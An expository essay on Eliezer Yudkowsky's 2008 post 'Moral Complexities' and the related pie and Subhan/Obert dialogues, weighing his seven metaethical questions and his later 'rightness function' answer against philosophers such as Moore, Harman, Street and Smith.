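# Yudkowsky's "Moral Complexities" and what any metaethics must explain

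## The post of July 2008 and the two views it questions

"Moral Complexities" is a short blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human rationality. He published it on 4 July 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, which he then shared with the economist Robin Hanson. It consists almost entirely of questions that test two common views of morality: that it is what people want, and that it is something people's wants cannot change.

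The LessWrong Wiki's *Metaethics sequence* lists 38 posts, most of them from between 20 June and 22 August 2008, and "Moral Complexities" is the eighth. The old Overcoming Bias posts are now archived on the forum LessWrong. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading that archive, gives "Moral Complexities" a reading time of one minute, shorter than the posts around it. Yudkowsky's *The Bedrock of Fairness* (2008), a dialogue about three people and a pie, appeared the day before. Two more dialogues, "Is Morality Preference?" and "Is Morality Given?", followed on 5 and 6 July, with reading times of eight minutes each.

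### Metaethics and its main positions

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean, what would make them true and how anyone could know them. "Killing people is wrong" is a moral claim, for example, and explaining what that wrongness consists in is part of metaethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* adds psychology to the list, because one question is how judging an act wrong can move a person not to do it.

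Yudkowsky made the same distinction in *Changing Your Metaethics*, posted on 27 July 2008. His example of a metaethical claim was "You shouldn't kill people because God prohibited it." The example is a little loose, since a philosopher could read it as another moral claim, that people ought to obey God. It becomes metaethical when the speaker means that being wrong simply is being against God's orders.

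Arguments about exceptions to moral rules are usually moral rather than metaethical. One reader of that post said that most people who condemn killing make exceptions for soldiers in a legitimate war or people fighting off an attacker, and asked how anyone could settle such cases without metaethics. Another replied that the usual reasons for these exceptions appeal to the value of life, which is an ordinary moral consideration.

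People agree about moral claims far more than about metaethical ones. Yudkowsky compares this to physics, where more people agree on special relativity than on any answer to "What is science?" He imagines a panel of theists, Platonists and Objectivists (followers of the novelist Ayn Rand) who all agree that killing is wrong. They disagree about what "wrong" means, and each insists that morality has no basis if their own account of it is false.

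Philosophers call one of the main accounts realism. Realists hold that moral facts exist and do not depend on what anyone thinks about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates this with a diamond, which is made of carbon even if everybody believes otherwise, but whose price would fall if everybody thought it worth less. Realists think moral facts are like the diamond's composition.

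Subjectivists think a moral claim reports the speaker's own attitude. "Stealing is wrong" means "I disapprove of stealing", and it is true whenever the speaker disapproves. Expressivists think the sentence expresses disapproval without reporting it. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer, an early defender of this kind of view, compared it to saying "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone. Such an utterance is neither true nor false. Error theorists agree with realists that moral claims attempt to state facts, but they think every attempt fails because there are no moral facts. An atheist similarly thinks the claim that God loves us fails because there is no God.

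### The pie in the forest

In the 3 July dialogue, three people, Xannon, Yancy and Zaire, walk into a clearing at the same moment and find a blueberry pie. All three want to divide it fairly. Yancy takes this to mean equal thirds, and Xannon would cut the pie the same way. Zaire wants half, with a quarter for each of the others, on the grounds that he is hungry.

Xannon proposes to settle the disagreement fairly as well, by averaging the three proposals so that each person's wishes get equal weight. The arithmetic is easiest in thirty-sixths of a pie, where a third is 12, a quarter is 9 and a half is 18.

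| Proposal | Xannon's share | Yancy's share | Zaire's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xannon's | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Yancy's | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Zaire's | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Average | 11 | 11 | 14 |

So Xannon and Yancy would each get 11/36 and Zaire would get 14/36. By asking for more, Zaire gains 2/36 over an equal split, and the other two lose 1/36 each.

Zaire rejects the result. He says there are two opinions about what fairness is, and he sees no reason to count one of them double because two people hold it. Weighting them equally would give him 15/36. He then claims that his theory is a hundred times as good as the other, and weighting the two that way would give him almost his half. The division now depends on the weights, which are as open to dispute as the shares were.

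Yancy complains that Xannon has counted Zaire's wishes twice. An equal split already takes them into account, since it treats Zaire as one of three people who want pie. Averaging then gives him extra for being selfish. A reader called Peiter added in the comments that if Zaire waits until the others have spoken and then claims the whole pie, the average moves further in his favour. He would get 20/36 of the pie, more than the half he first asked for. Xannon and Yancy could defend themselves by also claiming the whole pie each, which would bring the average back to thirds.

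Both complaints are about the procedure, so to answer them the three would need a fair way to choose how to weigh opinions about fairness, and whoever disliked the outcome could dispute that in turn. Xannon wonders whether fairness might be the limit of an infinite series of such steps. Yancy replies that the series has no natural stopping place, because for any statement, some possible mind will disagree with it.

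The regress rules out defining a fair division as whatever a fair procedure produces, because that definition uses the word "fair" to define itself. Procedures can still be useful, since three real people can toss a coin to settle the division and then eat.

Yancy also argues against treating fairness as agreement. If the three had grown up in a society where everyone believed that men should get twice as much pie as women, they would split the pie that way without objection, and the split would still be unfair. Xannon asks where this fairness exists, if not in human minds. Yancy answers with a worse case, a society in which men sell women like farm animals and nobody has ever imagined an alternative. If fairness is agreement, that society is fair until somebody first thinks of objecting.

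Yancy would stop the regress at once with a simple rule about pies, that equal shares are fair whether or not anyone accepts them. Zaire reasonably replies that if "fair" only means "equal", the word is redundant, and Yancy is using it to get more pie. On Zaire's account, the clearing contains only people who want things, like two monkeys with one banana. Xannon doubts that humans would have evolved moral feelings if crying "unfair" never had any effect. A bystander who comes upon a murder will side with the victim, so the victim's plea moves other people in a way that the murderer's wish does not. Yancy goes further, holding that the murderer would be in the wrong even with no bystander there. It matters to the victim to believe this, because someone who thought their own wish to live was wrong might not fight back.

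Nobody in the dialogue changes position. Several readers thought Yancy's rule too crude. Lewis Powell asked what would be fair if all three had been poisoned and the only antidote was one entire pie. A later commenter observed that nobody thinks it fair to give diabetics and everyone else equal portions of insulin. Another, signing as Dynamically Linked, asked why anyone should assume that the rule is simple. The poison and insulin cases refute "equal shares" as a definition of fairness, but they don't refute Yancy's thought that the regress has to end in a rule about pies, hunger and poison, not in a rule about whose opinion to count.

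### The two views and the seven groups of questions

"Moral Complexities" discusses the quarrel in general terms. Yudkowsky begins by saying that discussions of morality often center on two intuitions. People who share the first, which he calls morality-as-preference, tend to equate morality with what people want. Those who share the second, morality-as-given, regard morality as something you can't change by changing people. Zaire holds a blunt form of the first. Yancy speaks for the second, most plainly when insisting that morality would stay the same even if murderer and victim were both blind to it.

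Among academic positions, subjectivism is closest to morality-as-preference and realism is closest to morality-as-given, but the matches are rough. Expressivists also tie morality to attitudes, though they deny that moral claims describe those attitudes. And most realists would accept that changing people can change which acts are wrong. For example, if blows caused no pain or injury, the case against hitting people would be much weaker. But realists deny that people could make cruelty right by coming to approve of it.

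Yudkowsky asks people who hold morality-as-preference three groups of questions, which use the terms "terminal value" and "moral normality." A terminal value is something a person values for itself rather than for what it leads to. Moral normality is the body of ordinary moral judgments that a theory should preserve, such as the judgment that wanting to kill does not make killing right.

1. If morality is only what people want, why does "I want the pie" seem to differ in meaning from "It is right that I should get the pie", and why do people argue for the two in different ways?
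2. When and why do people change their terminal values, is there any such thing as moral error or moral progress, and why would anyone want to change what they want?
3. How does anyone ever do what they know they shouldn't, or want what they know is wrong, and does the view really add up to moral normality?

The other four groups are for people who hold morality-as-given. The third of these includes the word "godshatter", Yudkowsky's term for the many separate desires that natural selection gave humans, none of which is a desire for reproductive success itself.

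4. Could everyone be wrong about morality, and wrong too about how to correct their moral beliefs, and how would a morality so far out of reach differ from a stone tablet, found at random, with an order to commit suicide on it?
5. How does a world in which a moral claim is true differ from a world in which it is false, and if there is no difference, how does anyone perceive what is right?
6. If it is better for people to be happy than sad, why does morality look so much like godshatter?
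7. What would stop somebody from constructing an alien mind that judges morality differently?

Yudkowsky presents these as only some of the difficult questions. He answers none of them and cites no philosophers. He says he has notions of his own and is working up to presenting them. The next two posts do not present them, and *Is Morality Given?* opens with a warning that neither of its two speakers represents his position. He presented his own theory on 29 July, in *The Meaning of Right*.

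### The first readers' doubts

Under "Moral Complexities", a commenter named Jess asked whether everyone shouldn't "just grab a textbook on introductory moral philosophy". Another reader thought that would be ideal and recommended James Rachels's *The Elements of Moral Philosophy*. But Yudkowsky seemed more interested in metaethics than in which acts are right, the reader noted, and for that suggested the Stanford Encyclopedia, followed by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and Peter Railton. The reader added that a discussion that reinvented the wheel was still better than none.

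Jess had a point, because philosophers had already discussed much of this. The first question is close to one that G. E. Moore made famous at the start of the twentieth century, when he argued that a person can grant that something is pleasant, or that people desire it, and still sensibly ask whether it is good. The fifth is the standard worry about how anyone could detect moral facts that the senses do not reveal. Yudkowsky's list is valuable more because he asks both sides hard questions at once, and promises to answer them all with one theory, than because the questions are new.

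Paul Gowder had made a sharper complaint the day before, under the pie dialogue, asking whether Yudkowsky realised that political philosophers had written a huge literature on fair procedures. Yudkowsky answered that the existing literature rarely served his purposes. His dialogue was for people who asked "Friendly to who?" in response to his work on Friendly AI, his term for a powerful AI built so that its effects are good by human values. Gowder insisted that political philosophers do discuss whether people who disagree about what is fair can settle the matter at a higher level. Yudkowsky then asked how they would specify the task for a superintelligence that can work out moral questions only after someone has stated exactly what it should compute. Gowder called the question fascinating and doubted that it had a standard answer. This defence explains why Yudkowsky could not take his answer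 from a book on political philosophy, but not why he left out the philosophers who had already asked his questions.

A reader called Zubon made the same complaint about Yudkowsky's terminology. Yudkowsky had written of "metamoral" questions in those July comments, and he still preferred "metamorality" when he first posted *Changing Your Metaethics*. Zubon objected that coining a term for an established field, without mentioning the existing term, suggests ignorance of the field. Yudkowsky at first refused to change it, explaining that he used "ethics" more narrowly, for the rules that make cooperation work as opposed to terminal values, and that "metaethics" just sounded wrong to him. Zubon pressed the point, adding that a writer who cites only himself looks a bit like Ayn Rand. "Oh, forget it. You're right. Name changed," Yudkowsky wrote, though he insisted on the right to say "one metaethic,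 two metaethics".

"Moral Complexities" does not appear in *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, the edited selection of Yudkowsky's 2006 to 2009 posts published in 2015. The essays on metaethics went mostly into the book's fifth part, but the post is missing from the contents of that part in Read the Sequences' *Mere Goodness* and from the full list of essays for Yudkowsky's *Rationality*. The editors kept 12 of the 38 posts in the wiki's metaethics sequence, including "Created Already in Motion", which had come out three days before "Moral Complexities". They left out the post about the pie, the two dialogues that followed "Moral Complexities", and "The Meaning of Right".

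## The seven questions, argued from both sides

The two dialogues that followed "Moral Complexities" have the same two speakers, Subhan and Obert, whose names suggest "subjective" and "objective." Subhan defends the view that morality is nothing more than what people want, and Obert attacks it. In the first dialogue, published on 5 July, Obert questions Subhan. They switch roles in *Is Morality Given?*, published a day later. Yudkowsky gives both some good arguments.

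### Wanting the pie and having a right to it

If someone said "I want a slice of that pie," Obert would believe them. If the same person said it was right for them to get a slice, he would be sceptical and expect an argument. This difference is odd if both sentences only report a want.

Subhan suggests that the second sentence is about the listener's wants. Whoever holds the pie probably wants hungry people to eat, may not have noticed that this want applies here, and needs reminding. But people who are refused get indignant, and a failed reminder seems nothing to be indignant about. Subhan explains the indignation with evolutionary psychology. Indignant people warn the refuser that offending the tribe has consequences, and remind onlookers that they too want the hungry fed. On this account, morality is a widely shared want.

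Obert's counterexample is a German who hides Jews from the Nazis, against what the society around him wants. Subhan replies that such a person may take "good Christians" or "humanitarians" as their group. Obert offers to bet that people choose those groups by their moral beliefs. He adds that the German might dearly wish not to get involved and still feel bound to help, and that someone floating alone in space could feel the same difference between desire and duty.

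G. E. Moore raised a related difficulty in *Ethics* (1912). If "stealing is wrong" only reports the speaker's feelings, then a person who says it and a person who denies it are each describing their own feelings, and they don't disagree. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson replied in 1937 that people can disagree in attitude as well as in belief. Two friends who want to spend the evening together, one at the cinema and one at a concert, disagree even though neither has said anything false. This is a better defence of preference than Subhan's, because it explains that people give reasons to change each other's attitudes. A reader in *Seq rerun is morality preference*, a 2012 discussion of the first dialogue, argued more simply that "I want it" also differs from "it's yummy", yet nobody concludes that yumminess exists apart from people's tastes.

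So a difference in how people talk can't settle the question, though it is still worth knowing what they mean. The psychologists Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley (2008) gave people statements of fact, ethics, convention and taste, told them that somebody else disagreed, and asked whether one side had to be mistaken. Participants treated ethical statements as almost as objective as scientific ones, and more objective than conventions or tastes. Later work makes that result look fragile. Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Wright (2020) used a different design, and most of their participants denied that there are objective truths about most moral issues. Also in 2020, Lance Bush and David Moss argued that most people don't understand such questions as researchers intend. Bush has since argued that ordinary people have no determinate metaethical position. If he is right, neither Obert nor Subhan can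 appeal to what everyone means by "right".

### Changing one's values

Subhan first argues that people rarely change their values. Somebody who once admired Communism and now rejects it may have wanted higher living standards all along, and changed their mind after learning some Russian history. Subhan challenges Obert to find a case where a terminal value changes, and not just a belief about consequences.

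Obert's strongest example is the treatment of women. He says the Old Testament sets the death penalty for a woman who wears men's clothing and never explains how the rule benefits her. He infers that the people who wrote it did not count women's happiness as an end. He argues that later societies came to count it because people said "this is a great wrong", which obliges the other side to justify the treatment, while "I would prefer to treat women better" does not.

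Subhan replies that a random walk also looks like progress to someone at the end of it. If "better" means closer to today's values, today scores highest whichever way history went. This is a strong argument against one popular proof of moral progress, but it does not show that there has been none. Subhan himself goes on to describe what progress could be. If arguments tend to move people in a consistent direction, then a person's present values approximate the ones they would end up with, much as someone has to taste many pizzas before finding out which topping they like best. A moral error is then a gap between the two. This account fails if hearing the arguments in a different order would leave the same person with different values, because there would be nothing definite to approximate.

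David Hume gave the classic reason for doubting that argument can reach so far. In his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), a man says he exercises to keep his health, and wants health because sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he can give no further reason. As for why anyone would want to change what they want, one desire can easily be directed at another. The familiar example, from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay on free will, is an addict who craves a drug and wants to be rid of the craving.

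But Obert asks a harder question, which is why anyone would want their wants to be *more inclusive*. He imagines asking a slaveholder how it can be right to enslave people of another colour if it would be wrong to enslave the slaveholder's own family. If morality is just preference, the slaveholder can answer "I just like my own family better" and end the argument. Subhan guesses that humans have an instinct for fairness, a sense that the tribe should have the same rules for everyone. Obert credits three thousand years of moral philosophy. Subhan says one could test that, but even a clear result would only show how people came to find the argument persuasive. Anyone who lacked the instinct could still give the slaveholder's answer.

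### Doing what one knows is wrong

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denies that anyone knowingly does the worse thing. Most people think they have done this, which philosophers call weakness of will. Subhan can easily describe part of it. Somebody who says "I want to eat the pie, but the right thing is to share it" has two wants, and sometimes acts on the selfish one. When Obert defines a duty as something you must do whether you want to or not, Subhan calls this incoherent, since a brain can't want something whether it wants it or not. One reader suggested that this could make sense, because one part of a mind can want something regardless of what the other parts want.

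This doesn't explain why one outcome counts as a failure. People feel guilty when greed beats conscience, but generally not when conscience beats greed. On Subhan's account, a stronger want beats a weaker one in both cases. He could say that the moral want is the one people would endorse on reflection, but then morality is no longer just whatever people want. Obert suspects that "want" has been stretched to cover anything a mind might do, which seems fair to critics of the view that morality is mere wanting and is hard for Subhan to answer.

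Obert has the opposite problem, because it is unclear why knowledge of a moral fact should move anyone to act. The Australian philosopher Michael Smith put the two problems together in *The Moral Problem* (1994), as three claims that are each plausible and that seem not to fit together:

1. A moral judgment expresses a belief about an objective matter of fact.
2. Somebody who judges an act right is, other things equal, motivated to do it.
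3. Motivation requires a desire as well as a belief, and no belief guarantees any particular desire.

Expressivists give up the first claim. Some realists give up the second, and say that a person can know what is right and not care. Smith tries to keep all three. He thinks that to judge an act right is to believe that one would want to do it if one were fully rational. A rational person who believes this will want to do the act, and someone who believes it but doesn't want to is failing by their own standards. This allows for weakness of will, and it explains why giving in to greed, rather than resisting it, is the failure. Smith's account assumes that fully rational people would all end up with the same desires, and he accepts that if they would not, there are no moral facts of the kind he describes.

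### The stone tablet

Subhan gets Obert to admit that humans might have been born unable to perceive some moral truths, and without wanting to be cured. He then asks whether humans could be irrevocably mistaken in thinking murder wrong. If they couldn't be, human nature determines human morality after all. If they could, Subhan asks how such a morality differs from a stone tablet that says "Thou Shalt Murder" and gives no justification.

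Subhan models this argument on Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. On the first answer piety is independent of the gods, and on the second it looks arbitrary. Subhan tells Obert to replace "God" with "morality." Whatever authority people find, in scripture or in the structure of logic, they still have to decide whether to obey it, and Subhan says this decision expresses a preference.

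Obert answers, correctly, that this doesn't follow. A mathematician also has motives for accepting a proof, but the theorem is not about those motives. The tablet is harder to dismiss. One reader thought it quite possible that evolution left humans unable to perceive some moral facts, just as it gave human eyes, but not squid eyes, a blind spot. The comparison helps Obert explain partial error. People can discover the blind spot in their eyes because the rest of the eye works, and they can discover that they were wrong about slavery by relying on other moral beliefs, such as the belief that suffering matters. Other moral beliefs don't support the tablet in this way. It conflicts with nearly everything people believe about what is worth doing and gives them no reason to abandon those beliefs.

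That is a good reason to ignore the tablet, but only someone who starts from the moral beliefs humans already have can use it. A realist who gives this reason has to accept that total moral error is possible but that nobody could ever have grounds to act on that possibility. Subhan would presumably ask what remains of morality on this view.

### Detecting that murder is wrong

The fifth question in "Moral Complexities" asks *how* a world where a moral claim is true differs from one where it is false, then mistakenly supposes that the answer is "no." The dialogue also asks how anyone could detect the difference experimentally, and repeats the slip, as a reader noticed. The meaning is still clear enough. If nobody can detect a difference, how does anyone know that murder is wrong?

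Obert compares himself to a hunter-gatherer who believes the sky is blue because it looks blue and can't explain what the sky is. The philosopher Gilbert Harman had already explained why that is not enough, in *The Nature of Morality* (1977). A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks "there goes a proton," and the proton is part of the best explanation of what the physicist saw. If you turn a corner and see some youths set fire to a cat, you see at once that it is wrong. But to explain why you thought so, we need only the burning cat, your upbringing and your psychology, and the wrongness itself seems to add nothing to the explanation.

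J. L. Mackie, an Australian philosopher, published *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* in the same year. He argued that objective values would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe, because merely knowing about them would motivate a person to act. He also argued that people would need a special faculty to perceive them. He concluded that ordinary moral claims are false, which makes him an error theorist.

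Nicholas Sturgeon, a realist, replied to Harman in 1985 that moral facts do explain things. Hitler's depravity, for example, helps explain what he did. And if burning the cat had not been wrong, it would have had to be a different sort of act, such as one that caused no pain, and then you would not have thought it wrong. On this view, the ordinary facts determine whether an act is wrong, so two worlds can't differ only in whether murder is wrong. Likewise, in the realist case of *Debate morality is objective*, hitting a baby with a hammer is wrong because of what it does to the baby, no matter who approves.

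The 2012 discussion in *Seq rerun is morality preference* included much the same dispute. One participant asked for a single moral claim and a test that could show it false. Another described a man shooting at a barrel. A passer-by tells him that it is wrong because there is a child inside, looks in, finds the barrel empty and apologises. The first participant objected that the test assumes that shooting children is wrong. The other answered that scientific tests also rest on background assumptions, starting with the existence of the apparatus. This is a fair reply to the demand for a test free of all assumptions, but a weaker reply to Harman. The assumptions behind the cloud chamber have helped physicists make predictions, and it is hard to name a prediction that improves when one adds "and it was wrong" to a full description of the cat, the youths and the onlooker.

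Near the end of the second dialogue, Obert says he would prefer to act as though morality were real even if it were nothing more than preference. Some error theorists recommend this. *Beyond the Surf and Spray*, a defence of error theory, calls it fictionalism and rejects it in favour of "desirism", the policy of dropping moral talk altogether and finding out what one really wants. Subhan takes the desirist side here, comparing Obert to somebody who has stopped believing in Hell but still behaves as if God will punish sin.

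### Morality and natural selection

Subhan's next argument starts from love. Parental love and sexual romance are such obvious products of natural selection, he says, that the ancient Greeks could have deduced evolution from them. Yet people also think love is good. Set out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Natural selection explains why humans value love, happiness and the like.
2. Selection favoured these attitudes because they helped our ancestors to reproduce, and not because they were correct.
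3. If morality is independent of human nature, nothing connects what is good with what helped our ancestors to reproduce.
4. So if our moral beliefs are largely true, that is an enormous coincidence.

Obert can avoid the problem by saying that human moral beliefs are mostly false, but then he loses the moral normality he is proud of. He suggests instead that human moral beliefs evolved to match morality by luck, but gives in when Subhan replies "Horsemanure".

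The argument had been made before. In his 2002 Princeton dissertation, *The Terrible, Horrible, No Good, Very Bad Truth about Morality*, Greene rejected moral realism and used evolution and psychology to explain why it seems true. The best-known version is Sharon Street's "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006). Street asks realists whether the evolutionary pressures on our values are related to moral truth. If they aren't, trusting those values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. If they are related because selection favoured creatures who could perceive moral truth, then realists have made a scientific claim, and a poor one, because there is a simpler explanation in which creatures who cared for their children left more descendants. Subhan's argument covers only the first half of this dilemma.

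A reader of *Is Morality Given?* thought Subhan had been too gentle. The reader argued that game theory, evolutionary psychology and the spread of ideas completely explain why murder seems wrong to us, and so "screen off" that seeming from any moral fact, meaning that once we know this explanation, murder is equally likely to seem wrong to us whether or not there is a moral fact. Its seeming wrong would then be no evidence for one. The reader added that nobody knew the explanation for most of history, which is why morality-as-given feels normal, and doubted that a theory still has to respect that feeling.

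Another commenter applied the same argument to arithmetic. Evolution and experience explain why we think 5 is prime, so by the same reasoning our belief would be no evidence that it is. This wrongly assumes that the explanation is independent of the fact. People have failed to factorise 5 *because* it is prime, and that failure is part of their experience. So the screening argument works only if moral facts had no influence on how our moral beliefs evolved, which is the point in dispute.

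One reader could see how evolution would produce eyes, since light carries information about distant objects, but not what pressure could produce an ability to see morality. The reply was that evil is more like illness than light. Illness is not a fundamental part of the world either, but animals that can recognise it avoid infection and choose healthier mates, and people who can recognise a dishonest business partner also do better. This explains how people came to detect dishonesty and cruelty, but not how they detect that those things are *wrong*. The sceptic objected that we would have had the same intuitions even if the opposite acts had been right.

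The realist David Enoch gave a more careful reply in 2010. He argued that if survival is at least somewhat good, then selection pushed our ancestors roughly towards the truth by pushing them to value what helps survival, and they didn't need to perceive that truth. The only remaining coincidence is that survival is good, which seems a small one to accept. Critics complain that Enoch assumes a moral truth in order to defend our knowledge of moral truths. He does, but people also rely on their eyes when they check whether their eyes are reliable. A contributor to *Morality isn't objective*, a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, stated the underlying objection, which is that tracing a belief to a source doesn't debunk it unless there is reason to think the source unreliable. Street thinks she has given such a reason. Whether she has depends on whether we may use any moral beliefs in judging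 the source, and neither side has an argument on that point that the other accepts.

### The Space Cannibals

To test whether every mind must agree about murder, Subhan invents an alien species that evolved from cannibals, thinks killing is fun, and could never be persuaded by any fact or reasoning that murder is wrong. Obert asks why their society doesn't collapse, and Subhan answers that the aliens have private assassination companies that carry out vengeance contracts, and a fierce sense of honour about promises. When the authorities execute somebody for driving through a traffic light, the aliens bid against each other for the right to tear out the offender's throat.

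Obert doubts that such creatures are possible. Subhan answers that a mind is a physical device, and that for every possible mind that values a thing there is another that disvalues it just as much. Denying this means believing in a universally compelling argument, one that would persuade every possible mind. Then the Cannibals land on Earth and start slitting human throats. Obert says they are mistaken, but when asked where the mistake is, he can only guess that they have "a bad axiom."

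Some readers doubted the Cannibals too. One predicted that by the time they had a civilisation, many of them would say there should be a better way, just as some humans, whose ancestors evolved to eat meat, now condemn killing animals. That may well be true of evolved species, but Subhan's argument needs only one possible mind without such doubts, and somebody could build it on purpose. Another reader proposed that wrongness is a relation, like being under a table, so that murder can be objectively bad for humans and objectively good for aliens. The landing on Earth is awkward for this view, because the killer is an alien and the victim is human.

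Paul Gowder, who had complained about the pie dialogue, made the most important objection, which is that some possible minds also do mathematics, logic and the weighing of evidence differently. If disagreement from some possible mind shows that morality is only preference, it shows the same about logic, and then Subhan has no grounds for his own conclusions. Lewis Carroll described such a mind in "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895). The Tortoise accepts the premises of a simple argument but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles adds a further premise, that if the premises are true then the conclusion is true. When Achilles adds it, the Tortoise asks for another premise to connect that one to the conclusion, and so on forever. Nobody thinks the Tortoise's refusal makes logic optional. Yudkowsky had discussed Carroll's story in "Created Already in Motion".

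A reader answered Gowder that most minds with a different logic would fail to get what they want, and die out. The two cases do differ in this way. A Tortoise who rejects logic will do badly at anything it attempts, so a critic can tell it that it is failing at its own aims. The critic can't say this to the Space Cannibals, who manage well with their oaths and assassins. But Subhan's argument as he states it still fails, because it infers "they are not mistaken" directly from "no argument would persuade them," and Gowder's comparison shows that this doesn't follow. Obert still has no account of what the mistake is, though, and if the Cannibals are fully rational, they are a counterexample to the convergence that Smith was counting on.

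By the end Obert concedes that preference is "a lot easier to shoehorn into a universe of quarks." He still maintains that moral error and moral progress exist, and that murder would not become right if he wanted it to be. Subhan accuses him of appealing to consequences. Obert replies that it sounds to him more like "an incomplete reduction", one that explains morality in terms of simpler things but leaves part of it out.

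## Yudkowsky's answer and the objections to it

Yudkowsky tried to finish Obert's incomplete reduction in *The Meaning of Right* (29 July 2008). He starts by asking how a human brain comes to label some things "right". This is a question for cognitive science, and answering it doesn't settle any moral question. But he expects that people who know how the labelling works will find it easier to ask what really is right.

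### What "right" refers to

Suppose a train is heading for a child tied to the tracks, and a switch would stop it. If you should save the child, you should flip the switch. If a string flips the switch, you should pull the string, and if a button pulls the string, you should press the button. "Should" passes backward from an outcome to whatever causes it, as long as nothing else is at stake. It is hard to make sense of a morality in which you should save the child but should not flip the switch. Yudkowsky once doubted nearly every moral belief he had, including that human life has value, but he never thought to doubt this principle.

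Simple planning programs work in much the same way. The program works forward from its available actions, marking every state it can reach, and backward from its goal, marking every state that leads there. It has a plan where the two sets of marks meet. In a machine built to save children, the backward mark, "should", would mean only "leads to the child living".

Humans can also reason about rightness the way they reason about colour or poison. Someone who found it a good idea to take a waterskin on the last three hunts concludes that it is a good idea in general, and need not think it through again before each hunt. Yudkowsky thinks that evolution reused an older ability to reason about the attributes of objects. Reasoning this way saves a lot of planning, but it makes rightness look like a physical ingredient of acts. Some people who learn that physics has no such ingredient conclude that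 nothing is right.

He answers them with an example about remainders. In it, people's brains automatically register what is left over when a group of objects is divided into fives. These people can't count, but they have five words for the five ways a group can look. Seventeen is three fives with 2 left over, so in this respect seventeen objects look to them like a pair. Anyone can check that seventeen objects leave remainder 2, although no physical tag on the objects records it. The people would be wrong to guess that the quality they see is something like electric charge. They can also discover laws about remainders. Yudkowsky observes that groups that leave 7 when divided by ten often leave 2 when divided by five. In fact they always do, because 10k + 7 = 5(2k + 1) + 2. If an illness made everybody see seventeen objects the way they now see eighteen, the seventeen would still leave 2.

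Yudkowsky argues that rightness is a property of this kind, but that the computation behind it is enormous. It covers whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, whether justice was done, and a great deal more. Nobody can write this rightness function down, just as nobody could list the neurons in their brain, though everyone uses it all day. It also includes the moral arguments that would move a person who heard them. He therefore holds that people's present values only approximate the values they would have after hearing all the arguments, "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent".

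### The pill

Suppose that somebody will slip Anna a pill tonight that makes her want to kill people. Today she wonders whether killing will be right tomorrow. There are two ways to write "right" as a function:

- right(person, act) looks up the standards that the person has at the time and applies them to the act.
- right(act) applies one particular set of standards, the same set every time.

| | Before the pill | After the pill |
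|---|---|---|
| Two-place: right(Anna, killing) | No | Yes |
| One-place: right(killing) | No | No |

The pill changes the standards that the two-place function uses for Anna. The one-place function does not take Anna as an input, so nothing that happens to her can change its output. Yudkowsky, who tells the story about himself, holds that people mean the one-place function when they say "right". On this view, Anna may well kill somebody tomorrow, but something other than morality will control her actions.

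He had prepared readers for this in *Changing Your Metaethics*, where he distinguished a calculator that works out 2 + 3 from one that works out what it will display when someone presses those keys. If a fault makes both display 6, the first is wrong and the second is right. In his view, morality resembles the first calculator, because a brain computes it but it isn't about the brain.

Still, the standards in the one-place function need a source. You can get a one-place function by permanently filling the first slot of the two-place function with Anna, either as she is today or as she would be after hearing every argument. Most objections to the theory are about this step.

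### What becomes of the seven questions

The theory gives the following answers to "Moral Complexities", though Yudkowsky doesn't set them out as a list.

1. "I want the pie" reports a desire. "It is right that I should get the pie" is a claim about what the rightness function returns, which depends on things like hunger and fairness, so the speaker owes reasons. Other people respond to those reasons because their own functions are similar.
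2. Terminal values can change when people hear arguments that their own standards already count as good ones. Moral error is the gap that Subhan described between present and eventual values, and moral progress narrows it. People who thought they should enslave defeated enemies were mistaken in this sense.
3. People who knowingly do wrong are acting on something other than morality. This explains why giving in to greed is a failure and resisting it isn't. It is also Yudkowsky's thinnest answer, because he doesn't explain what the other thing is or how it wins.
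4. Everyone could be wrong about a great deal, but not about everything. If no argument could ever bring humans to accept what is on the stone tablet, it isn't about morality.
5. Two worlds can differ in whether the child survived but, as Sturgeon also thought, not in moral facts alone. People perceive what is right by computing it, and they can get it wrong, as they can with a long sum.
6. Morality looks like godshatter because the rightness function is made of godshatter. Natural selection explains why humans compute this function, but the function doesn't include a rule to do whatever natural selection favours.
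7. Nothing stops anyone from building an alien mind with other standards. But that mind would be computing something else, and would not be judging *morality* differently.

In his last answer, Yudkowsky agrees with Subhan that no argument would persuade every possible mind, and admits that this means giving up a hope. His example is a paperclip maximizer, an imagined mind that wants only to fill the universe with paperclips. He is more hopeful about humans, whose brains are mostly alike. But if one of the people in the pie story is a psychopath who demands the whole pie, there may be nothing to do except insist that fairness means a third each. Yudkowsky also gives up on any source of morality outside humanity, and repeats Subhan's point that even if there were one, people would still have to decide whether to obey it.

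He had argued for the fourth answer in an earlier post. In 1999 he believed he knew nothing about morality, and that for all he knew it required human extinction. He later decided this belief was incoherent. The philosopher Donald Davidson had pointed out that if you think beavers are pure white, live in deserts and weigh 300 pounds, you don't have any beliefs about beavers. His reason was that you must get something right about a subject before you can be wrong about the rest. Similarly, if you really knew nothing about morality, you couldn't rule out that it consists of doing whatever Emperor Ming says. And anyone who distrusts evolution as a moral guide is already relying on some moral knowledge.

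This does refute total ignorance. Yudkowsky then suggests that if some moral beliefs are built into the question, we may as well start with others too, such as the belief that joy is better than sorrow. That doesn't follow so easily, because a realist can reply that only something abstract is built in, for example that morality is what everyone has reason to do, and that every particular moral belief remains open to doubt.

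### Moore's open question

Moore thought that people can sensibly ask "But is it good?" about any natural property, such as being pleasant or desired, and he concluded that goodness is not a natural property. The rightness function seems vulnerable to this argument, since one can ask why that function is right.

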